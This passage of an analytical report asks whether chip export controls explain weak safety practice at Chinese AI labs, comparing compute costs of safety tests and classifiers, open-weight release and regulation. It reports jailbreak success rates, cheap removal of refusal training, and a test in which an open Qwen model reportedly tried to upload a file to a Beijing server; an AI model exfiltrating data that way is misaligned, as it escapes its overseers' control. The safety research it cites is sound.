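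The compute used for safety training is harder to estimate, because labs rarely separate it from the rest of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, less than 0.2%, so any safety training within it took even less. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek's later models go through much heavier post-training. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding and then merged them into one. V3's share is therefore a poor guide to how much compute safety training uses now.

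Compute for the tests priced here costs tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allows for testing would have to pay for people.

### What it costs to check every request

Filters are different because the compute they need grows with the number of users. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers, which are smaller models that check conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve the model. If a lab's chips could serve 1,000 users at once without the filter, they could serve about 808 with it, so the lab would have to turn away almost a fifth of its traffic or buy more chips. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that this overhead and the number of harmless requests refused limited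 the first system's practical use, even at Anthropic.

The later version needs far less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% on traffic to the company's Claude Opus 4 model. The engineers reached that figure in stages, the first of which increased the overhead. The two middle figures in this table are approximate, because they apply the compute ratios that Cunningham and colleagues published to the first version's 23.7% overhead, although the systems guarded different models.

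| Design | Added serving compute |
|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 23.7% |
| One filter that reads both together | about 36% |
| A light filter for everything, and a stronger one for the suspicious tenth | about 7% |
| A check of the model's internal activity first, and a stronger filter for whatever it flags | about 1% |

The last design takes little extra compute because the first check reuses numbers the model has already computed. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and Anthropic had earlier explored a related method that adds only one layer's worth of compute. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, so one more would add roughly 2.5% to its compute.

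On a service that handled a trillion tokens a day, the new filter's 1% would equal the compute needed to run the model on 10 billion tokens. Within three days, the filter would use more compute than the extravagant network-attack test. The old filter would use as much as ten such tests every day. A chip shortage would therefore be more likely to limit filtering than any other safety practice, at least at labs that had only the older designs to copy.

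The lower-compute design also required a lot of human work. Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, in 198,000 attempts, to find its weaknesses. A lab that copied the design would save chips but would still need researchers to build the checks and people to attack them.

Chinese labs' response to the new design could also show whether a lack of compute held them back. If it did, we would expect them to start filtering requests about weapons and cyberattacks, now that a published method adds about 1% to compute. Some may not need a new filter. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules already require models to refuse certain requests. A lab that complies by filtering every request could train the same filter to catch requests for malware, with almost no extra compute per request.

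### Comparing the gaps

The test by compute intensity compares how far Chinese labs lag in each practice with how much compute the practice uses. In a simple form,

gap = *a* + *b* × compute,

where *a* is the gap in practices that need no compute, and *b* shows how much the gap widens as practices use more. A direct effect of the chip shortage would make *b* positive. It cannot produce *a*, because a lab with no spare chips can still publish a document. A large *a* has to come from somewhere else, such as low priority, different rules or a shortage of staff.

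The Index's domain grades allow a rough first estimate of the direct effect of chip constraints. The American lead is 0.3 to 0.5 points larger in risk assessment, which includes testing, than in the three domains that need almost no compute (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing). If chip constraints caused all of that difference, their direct effect would be half a point at most. But risk assessment also covers bug bounties and independent review, which need money and openness more than compute.

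The Future of Life Institute's findings on individual practices are more informative. This table shows the number of labs where the institute found evidence of each practice.

| Practice | Compute needed | American labs (of 5) | Chinese labs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Almost none | 5 | 0 |
| Published whistleblower policy | Almost none | 2 | 0 |
| Published system prompts, or a description of how the model should behave | Almost none | 3 | 0 |
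| Reported tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | Little, for question sets | 5 | 0 |
| Reported tests of the model's ability to do AI research | More, since these use agents | 4 | 0 |
| Trial of whether the current flagship model helps people cause harm | Little, but many participants | 0 | 0 |

The Chinese labs lag as much in publishing a framework as in reporting tests for weapons risk, and slightly more than in reporting tests of AI research ability. If a lack of chips were directly causing these gaps, the labs would lag less in publishing a framework, which needs no chips, than in testing. A missing practice also doesn't always mean a lab lacks compute, since the American labs had plenty of chips and still didn't run the kind of trial in the last row on their current flagship models.

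However, every entry in the Chinese column is zero, so the gap in each row equals the American count. If the chip shortage did stop DeepSeek from running compute-heavy agent tests, the table would look the same, because DeepSeek does not report tests that need little compute either. So the counts show that something other than a direct lack of compute produces a large gap, but they cannot rule out that the chip shortage also affects the compute-heavy practices.

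A lab can also get a zero for work it did but didn't publish. The institute's entry for Z.ai's GLM-5 records that the company released the same version of the model that went through its final safety tests, but contains no details of the biological or chemical tests. A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for the missing details, because publishing the results of a finished test uses almost no compute.

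A safety framework can also require scarce chips. Writing one takes little compute, but a framework that promises tests before every release commits the lab to the compute those tests need. A lab short of chips might avoid the promise for that reason. Whistleblower policies and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) carry no such commitment, so comparing labs on them better separates chip constraints from other causes. The Chinese labs publish neither. Several American labs don't either, so the gap is narrower on these practices, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain it.

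The missing tests that need the least computing power are the strongest evidence against a direct effect of chip scarcity. The American lab xAI reported its Grok 4.1 model's results on public question sets about hazardous biology and cyberattacks. The reviewers still complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, but the institute found nothing this extensive from DeepSeek or Alibaba. A lab could run comparable question sets in a few dozen chip-hours.

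Z.ai also ran a test that needed more compute than that. Its technical report gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which asks an agent to reproduce known flaws in real software. The version Anthropic uses has 1,507 tasks. Z.ai presented the score as evidence of the model's ability, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. So Z.ai had enough compute to test a dangerous ability, but it had not decided what score would be worrying and what to do about it, which takes little compute.

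DeepSeek shows a similar pattern. The tables of contents of both *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* list many evaluations but no section on safety. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on coding, office work and scientific tasks, then repeated tests with different amounts of reasoning and different agent software. Each repetition uses about as much compute as an agent safety test of the same length. Capability tests help engineers improve the model, so DeepSeek had a business reason to put them first. This choice reflects priorities, and the calculations above suggest that safety tests would have needed little extra compute.

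The published scores are least informative about filtering, the safety practice that uses the most compute, because CAISI tested downloaded models and so bypassed any filters on the labs' own services. Finding out whether filtering lags more than the other safety practices would require testing those online services. If it does, that would be the best evidence so far that chip constraints directly weaken safety practice.

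### Engineers' time and managers' attention

Defenders of the chip claim can reasonably reply that a chip shortage takes up staff time as well as compute. Engineers who might have built safety tests work instead on getting more out of each chip, and managers who are always short of compute have little attention for anything else. On this account, a shortage can also weaken practices that need little compute, so the large gap in practices that need almost none is no longer evidence against the chip claim.

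DeepSeek's reports show how much work this efficiency takes. For V3, the company's engineers wrote custom software to overlap computation with communication between chips. This matters especially on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. For V4, they redesigned the model's attention mechanism for long texts, trained parts of the model to work with lower-precision numbers, and wrote new low-level code for training and serving. With V4.1-Flash, they cut the memory that the model keeps for each token to 890 bytes, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model did.

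Safety tests need some of the same people. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for agent benchmarks, they found that setting up a single one could take a person-week. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks more, so they wrote a system that spreads them across hundreds of machines. A lab that wanted ten such tests could easily find the compute but struggle to spare engineers to set them up.

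Labs would do some of this efficiency work even without export controls. DeepSeek says it compressed V4.1-Flash's memory to make long agent tasks cheaper to serve, which a lab with plentiful chips would also want. Anthropic's engineers put similar effort into their classifiers, and they face no such controls. The indirect effect includes only the extra work a lab does because American rules limit its chips, such as adapting its software to Huawei chips.

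The size of the effect also depends on how much priority the lab gives safety. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 200 engineers, 30 of whom adapt models to Chinese chips. The lab assigns 2% of the remaining 170 to safety, which is between three and four people. If the chip shortage ended and all 30 became available, the same 2% would be four people. If the lab instead raised the share to 10% while the shortage continued, it would have 17. In this example, low priority reduces safety work far more than the chip shortage does.

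That calculation assumes that managers divide staff in fixed proportions, but their attention may not work that way. A founder who spends every week looking for chips might never appoint anyone to run safety tests, and easing the shortage could then take the lab from having no safety testers to having a small team. A whistleblower policy needs only one person to take charge of it, so a small change in attention could matter a great deal.

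Looking at whose time a practice needs can help distinguish overstretched staff from low priority. The people who adapt models to Huawei chips could also build agent tests, so those tests should suffer when chips run short. These engineers would not normally write a whistleblower policy, which lawyers and personnel managers at a large company such as Alibaba could do however busy the engineers were. If a lab lacks agent tests but has written policies, overstretched engineers are a plausible cause. The Future of Life Institute finds written policies missing too. It credits Alibaba with safety work by its Qwen and security teams, but Alibaba has published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblower policy. Z.ai likewise gets credit for some protections against risks from using its models internally, which take engineering effort, but it lacks a clear channel for whistleblowers. This fits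 low priority for published commitments better than a shortage of engineers, although different legal expectations could also explain it.

A lab's other optional work is a second clue to whether its staff are too busy for safety work. If they are, the lab should also cut back on long technical reports, free software and repeated capability tests. DeepSeek still produces detailed reports with a wide range of evaluations. It may keep producing them when it cuts other work because they attract users and recruits, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that its staff have no time to run a public safety benchmark.

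Timing would also help show whether a chip shortage is the cause. When a lab finishes moving to a new kind of chip, or signs a large contract for rented compute, some of its engineers become free. If the shortage had been holding safety work back, some of these engineers should move to safety within a few months, even if the lab's rules and competitors stay the same. If safety was a low priority, they would all go to the next model or to new products. A study would need to know when the engineers became free, because getting the chips into use may keep them busy long after delivery.

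An outside organisation could also run a more direct experiment by offering to carry out complete safety tests for several labs, using its own staff and chips. A lab that lacked only people or compute would have good reason to accept, while one that saw little value in testing might refuse, or accept only if it could keep the results private. The nearest real case is DeepSeek paying Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, which suggests that a lab can pay for outside staff while chips are still scarce. But DeepSeek may also have begun to take safety more seriously, and its reasons would be easier to judge if other labs received the same offer.

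## Open-weight business models and release pressure

Most safety tests need little compute, so a lab that skips them probably has a reason other than a chip shortage. Its business model may be one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download their main models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers. Publishing a model's weights makes the model harder to protect and gives the lab less reason to pay for protection, however many chips it has.

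### What a lab gives up with the weights

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and shut the service down. These measures require control over access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, so a developer can't enforce them on every copy once the weights are public. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model, mainly refusals of dangerous requests.

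Users can also remove a model's safety training. Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use technology, reported one attempt in a 2026 article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. It cost less than $200 and cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly 1%. The group also tested two models without their safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of its requests for help with terrorism. Such modified copies are available on the same public websites as the originals, and the developer cannot recall either.

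Open release also makes safeguards less valuable to the lab. When another company hosts Moonshot's Kimi K3, that company can collect the users' fees. Moonshot still sells its own subscriptions, and Stanford HAI found that Chinese open-weight developers hope free users will move on to paid products. But if a lab serves only a fifth of its model's users, it pays the full cost of designing a filter that covers only that fifth, and anyone with bad intentions can use an unfiltered copy.

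Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

A careful lab could instead conclude that it has more reason to test an open model before release, because it can't take the model back afterward. Two Chinese labs have published safety work on open models. Stanford HAI lists a section on safety evaluations in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, and a 12-page safety report that DeepSeek included with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. Open release also doesn't justify lacking a whistleblower policy.

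Comparing open and closed models from the same developer would best show the effect of open release. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested AI agents, comes close to this with two OpenAI models. Direct attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time against the open model, gpt-oss-120b, and indirect attacks 32.8% of the time. All the closed models did substantially better, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Export controls cannot explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, but open release may not explain all of it either, because gpt-oss-120b is older.

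### Do chip limits push labs to publish?

Moonshot offers the best reason to think that limited compute encourages open release. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its compute, but it still planned to publish the weights within days. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says this could make commercial sense because other companies can run the model on their own chips, so it reaches users whom Moonshot cannot serve. Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

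Moonshot published Kimi K2 a year before the July 2026 shortage, so that shortage cannot have started the company's practice of releasing open weights, though a longer-running one might have. DeepSeek and Z.ai are in a similar position, since neither has its own cloud and both rely on other companies' computers to reach many of their customers.

Alibaba is harder to explain this way, since it is China's leading cloud provider and still published the broadest family of open models among the four developers that Stanford HAI profiled. It has an obvious commercial motive, because companies that build on Qwen may rent Alibaba's cloud to run it.

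Baidu's history also suggests that chip constraints only partly explain why Chinese labs release their weights. The company pursued a closed strategy for more than two years under the chip rules, and its chief executive was among China's loudest advocates of closed models. It published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek's open R1 became famous. Stanford HAI says the success of open models puts competitive pressure on other developers.

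Labs have other motives for open release too. Researchers gain credibility abroad when others can examine their work, which presumably helps with recruitment. Foreign customers who don't want to send data to China can run an open model on their own machines. Open release also suits labs that compete on price. Kimi K3 costs about a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through the developers' own services, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

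The Chinese state also encourages openness. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open source five years before the US chip export controls. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, so this encouragement may have mattered less than official rhetoric suggests. Beijing now presents openness as the alternative to the US controls. If that message leads labs to release models openly, the controls have encouraged open release even at labs with enough chips.

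In their own announcements, the labs give more flattering reasons. Alibaba and MiniMax wanted to cut costs and remove barriers for developers, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Moonshot's statement on K3, which Xinhua relays, mentions "constrained hardware resources", but only to boast that the team had raised computing efficiency by 250% despite them. These statements are weak evidence either way, because a company gains nothing by telling customers that it gave a model away because it ran out of servers.

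Some labs have recently become less open, or less free:

- Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence required only attribution from very large users. For K3, large-scale users need a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).
- TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes how Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are all turning open licences into a way to charge.
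- Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). In August it had promised to publish the weights of the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.
- Beijing is considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Techstrong.tv's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves* relays.

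Moonshot kept publishing its weights, releasing those of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month Qwen4-Max came out, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). This contrast fits the chip explanation, because Alibaba has a cloud to serve its own model on and Moonshot doesn't. But chips do not readily explain why Alibaba changed its mind between August and November. The US rules tightened that autumn, which if anything should have pushed Alibaba towards open release. A wish to earn more from each user is a simpler explanation.

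Alibaba announced more safety work with the closed model. It removed training data that would improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Closing the model may have given Alibaba a commercial reason to do this work, but Alibaba may also have been responding to outside scrutiny. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba could have done the same safety training for an open model.

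### One set of numbers, two answers

The estimated effect of chip limits on safety depends heavily on whether those limits cause open release. In a hypothetical example, there are 40 labs, half of them short of chips, and each lab has a safety score from 0 to 100.

| | Closed labs | Open labs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough chips | 15 labs, each scoring 60 | 5 labs, each scoring 40 | 55 |
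| Short of chips | 5 labs, each scoring 55 | 15 labs, each scoring 35 | 40 |

The labs short of chips score 15 points lower on average. Comparing open labs only with open labs, and closed labs only with closed labs, reduces the difference to 5 points.

Suppose first that the shortage drove ten of the labs in the bottom row to publish weights they would otherwise have withheld. Open release is then a mediator. The shortage directly lowers the row's average by 5 points. It also makes half the labs in that row open, which lowers each of their scores by 20 points and the row's average by another 10. The full effect is 15 points, and an analyst who holds open release constant misses two thirds of it.

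Now suppose that every lab chose its business model before chips became scarce, for unrelated reasons. The open labs earned less from their users, could afford fewer chips, and so ended up more often in the bottom row. Open release is then a confounder. The shortage accounts for only 5 points, but an analyst who ignores business models would attribute 15 to it, three times the true figure. Some of this shortage would also come from a lack of money, so it would not count as a chip constraint. Brookings names both compute and capital among the limits that shape Chinese labs' strategies, and a lab's total compute does not separate the two.

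The truth may lie between the two cases. If *m* is the share of the extra open release that the shortage caused, then

effect of the shortage = 5 + 10*m*.

If the shortage accounts for half of the extra open release, the effect is 10 points. Nobody has measured *m* for real labs. Chan's view implies a value above 0 and below 1, and the behaviour of Alibaba and Baidu suggests it is well below 1.

Even the 5 points could be wrong. A lab that publishes its weights despite having plenty of chips may have founders who are strongly committed to openness, and who may also dislike restrictions on what a model will answer. If so, open labs with enough chips score only 40 partly because of their founders, and comparing them with the other open labs would understate the direct harm of a shortage.

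### Western labs that publish their weights

Developers that publish weights but face no export controls can show how much open release weakens safety practice when chip access isn't restricted. A well-known test of a Chinese model included such a comparison. In January 2025, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program against DeepSeek R1, using 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful tasks. R1 complied with all 50.

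A brochure from Cisco (2025) gives the results for five American models alongside R1's. The last column converts the percentages back into requests.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded | Out of 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% | 50 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% | 48 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Closed | 86% | 43 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% | 32 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% | 18 |
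| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 26% | 13 |

In Cisco's test, the results for the two open models, R1 and Llama, differed by two requests. Meta was not subject to chip export controls, so they can't explain Llama's result. The test cost Cisco less than $50, so a shortage of compute would not have stopped DeepSeek from running a similar one before release.

Ten months later, Cisco's researchers published a broader comparison, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). They tested eight open-weight models with single requests and with longer conversations, in which an attacker can start innocently and build up to the harmful request. They also read what each developer had written about safety when it released the model.

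| Model | Under US chip controls? | Successful attacks, single request | Successful attacks, conversation | Developer's account of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | No | 22.0% | 92.8% | Says only that the model has no moderation mechanisms |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | No | 16.7% | 87.0% | Describes some precautions, but leaves users to tailor safety |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | Yes | 12.7% | 86.2% | None |
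| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | 18.1% | 79.7% | None |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | No | 6.4% | 54.2% | Describes steps against malicious retraining |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | Yes | 7.4% | 48.4% | Reports safety benchmarks and admits weaknesses |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | No | 6.4% | 39.7% | Reports jailbreak tests and steps against malicious retraining |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | No | 15.3% | 25.9% | Describes safety protocols and steps against malicious retraining |

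Attacks made in a single request succeeded on average 12.7% of the time against the three Chinese models and 13.3% against the five Western ones. Attacks made over a conversation succeeded 71.4% of the time against the Chinese models and 59.9% against the Western ones. Without Gemma, a Western model with only one billion parameters, that gap shrinks from 11.5 points to 3. Averages of so few models are unreliable, but success rates clearly vary much more within each group than between the two.

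The results follow the developers' approach to safety more closely than their access to chips. Chang and colleagues describe Meta and Mistral as labs that often publish capable models with light safeguards and leave further safeguards to whoever deploys them. OpenAI and Google keep their best systems closed but also publish open models. A scandal over an open model could damage their main business, which may be why they put more into safeguards for these models. Zhipu did much better than Alibaba under the same chip rules, although Alibaba has its own cloud.

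Meta is better evidence than Mistral against the claim that chip constraints explain weak safety practice at Chinese labs. Meta has plenty of chips, yet in long conversations its Llama model did about as badly as Qwen3. Mistral came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, below all three Chinese labs, but it is much smaller than the American leaders and may be short of compute for lack of money.

Meta has a modest lead in another set of scores, from Stanford's HELM Safety, a group of five benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists averages of 0.91 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.87 for DeepSeek R1, out of a possible 1. On HarmBench, one of the five, Llama scored 0.66 and R1 scored 0.47. Among closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench, almost the same as the open Llama, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40, below R1.

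The most recent comparison is in the Tech Against Terrorism study that also priced the removal of safeguards. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The organisation concluded that whether models were open or closed did not separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. MiniMax's result suggests that a lab under chip controls can train a model to refuse well. But the testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks, which is about the easiest test a model could face, and only four of the models were closed.

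Closed models vary just as widely under more determined attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 of them, all American. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks in longer conversations ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% across the models. The weakest closed model was therefore about as easy to manipulate as Llama 3.3 or Qwen3. Keeping the weights private lets a developer add protection but doesn't ensure that it will.

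These tests show that open release and a developer's priorities can produce weak refusals without any chip shortage. Because the tests measure only refusals, they cannot explain why Chinese labs publish so few safety policies and dangerous-capability tests. Meta published open models and has a safety framework, so open release doesn't prevent a lab from having one.

### Less time to test

Release pressure can weaken safety practice even at a lab with ample chips. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had tested GPT-4 for six months, was giving testers only days with its new o3 model (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Sources said the company wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialist data to test how dangerous they could become if misused, but it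 had done this only with older, less capable models. One tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had given outside testers early versions of its models, including versions with fewer safeguards. A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, but people involved in the 2025 testing said it had become less thorough, and greater efficiency doesn't resolve that complaint.

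The OpenAI testers also said that they lacked resources, even though OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry, according to an estimate in Understanding AI. The same complaint from testers in Beijing or Hangzhou therefore does not show that export controls are to blame.

A few days are enough to run most tests. Even the oversized set of network attacks estimated earlier would take about seven hours on the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. People need longer to read the results, work out what went wrong, retrain the model and test it again, so a rushed schedule harms this work most.

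Chinese labs would face plenty of release pressure even without export controls. Three large companies from other parts of China's tech industry have begun building their own language models, according to The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Startups that already had to keep up with Alibaba and DeepSeek now have more rivals for users and investment.

Chip limits could still add to the pressure to release. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI found the model's cyber safeguards weak, but Moonshot kept to its schedule. Delaying the weights would have required no chips, but Moonshot had already turned away new subscribers, so each week of delay would have kept K3 from people other companies could have served using the weights. The shortage may therefore have given Moonshot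 a motive to hurry, though no public evidence shows that it reasoned this way.

A shortage can also slow a lab down and give it more time between releases. Moonshot, for example, expects to slow down if it loses its overseas compute. So release pressure may be a mediator that makes the effect of a shortage either worse or better.

Release pressure may also be a confounder, but it would bias the estimate in the opposite direction from open release. A lab that releases models quickly may attract investors and use their money to rent more chips, while testing less because it is in a hurry. Release pressure would then lower safety scores at labs with more chips. An analyst who ignored it would underestimate how much a chip shortage harms safety practice, whereas ignoring open release in the 40-lab example exaggerated that harm.

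To separate the effects of competition and chip constraints, a researcher would need the number of days between the end of training and the release of each model. This gap should shrink when rivals are about to launch if competition is the cause, and change when the lab gains or loses compute if chips are the cause.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distilling a rival's model lets a lab release sooner. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) argues that distillation radically cuts research costs, because the lab benefits from work its rival paid for. A lab short of chips has an extra reason to distill, so distillation may be another mediator, but it would also save money for a lab with plenty of chips.

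The effect of distillation on safeguards depends on which of the stronger model's outputs the lab collects. A lab that wants a better coding model will collect successful answers to coding problems, and few of those contain refusals, so the new model can learn the skill without the stronger model's caution. A lab that also collected refusals might copy some of that caution at little cost.

There is hardly any direct evidence on which happens. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including distillation, may have compromised R1's safety, but its test did not separate distillation from the other methods. The distillation Cisco describes is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller models, which cannot have weakened R1 itself. A better experiment would train two copies of a small model on the same coding answers, add the stronger model's refusals to the training data of only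 one, and compare how often each copy refuses harmful requests.

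## Regulatory priorities, company culture and talent

Chinese labs do some safety work no matter how few chips they have, because the state requires it. Most of the required work concerns a model's outputs, especially on Chinese politics. If labs under chip limits do the safety work that regulators enforce and skip the rest, enforcement may explain the gaps better than the chip limits do.

### What a public service has to pass

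China's basic regulation for generative AI is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. It requires companies that offer AI-generated content to the public to exclude anything that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Services that could shape public opinion must also register with the authorities before launch.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, made these duties testable in February 2024. Under its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, a company assesses its own service and submits a report when it registers. A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The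 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting registration and testing.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", a heading that covers harm to the national image and calls to overthrow the state, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

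| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people, 1,000 by software | 90% |
| The model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data contain no "illegal and unhealthy" material | None | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of all data by software | 96% and 98% |

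The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China. The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filter alters them, so a lab can't pass by adding a filter to a badly trained model. It has to train the model to meet the mark, and if it publishes the weights, they include the effects of that training.

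After launch, companies must also check what users type and announce that they will suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. They need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and a reviewer must approve every item of safety training data. Under the appendix, companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and update the question banks monthly.

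Labs may not do all of this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

### Rules on extreme risks

The list of 31 risks does not mention cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control over AI. In one sentence of the 2024 document, TC260 did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no question bank or pass mark to that sentence, and the 2025 standard leaves it out of its requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms.

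Official guidance covers more than the standard does. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework proposes that developers exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training, and also discusses loss of human control.

Regulatory activity increased in 2026. TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* describes a draft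 that would sort AI applications into five security levels and that lists risks including those to the physical world and influence on people's thinking. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework the same month.

Some of the new rules are binding, but most of those cover other subjects. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two sets from April 2026. One regulates AI companions, with special protection for children. The other requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that condition. TC260 also published a 90-page report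 on AI agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

Chinese labs hear more from officials about extreme risks than they did in 2023, but the checks they must pass to register a service are still about content.

### Enforced work and voluntary work

Chip shortages have not stopped labs from working on content control. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft its predecessor. DeepSeek had staff available to help write the state's safety framework, although it has not published one of its own.

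This shows that a lab with scarce chips can do safety work when it has to, but not that it could do every kind, because the required tests take little compute. All three question banks together contain as few as 3,000 questions, which would take about four chip-hours on the earlier estimates for DeepSeek-V3. The manual checks cover at least 5,600 items for a text-only model. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. Filtering what users type takes more compute, but the standard lets companies use keyword lists as well as classifiers, and matching keywords takes almost none.

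The comparison therefore works best for voluntary practices that resemble the required ones.

| Required for content | Closest voluntary practice | What the lab would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A bank of test questions | Questions about weapons and cyberattacks | Specialists to write and grade them |
| Training the model to refuse | Refusing to help with malware or pathogens | New examples |
| Checking what users type | Detecting dangerous requests | New categories for the same filter |
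| Repeating the assessment after major updates | Testing the model as an agent | Simulated environments and engineers to build them |

A lab that does everything in the first column has the staff, software and compute for most of the voluntary practices in the second. If it omits the first three of these, a chip shortage is a poor explanation. Too few chips could still explain why it omits the fourth, although engineers are probably scarcer than compute there too.

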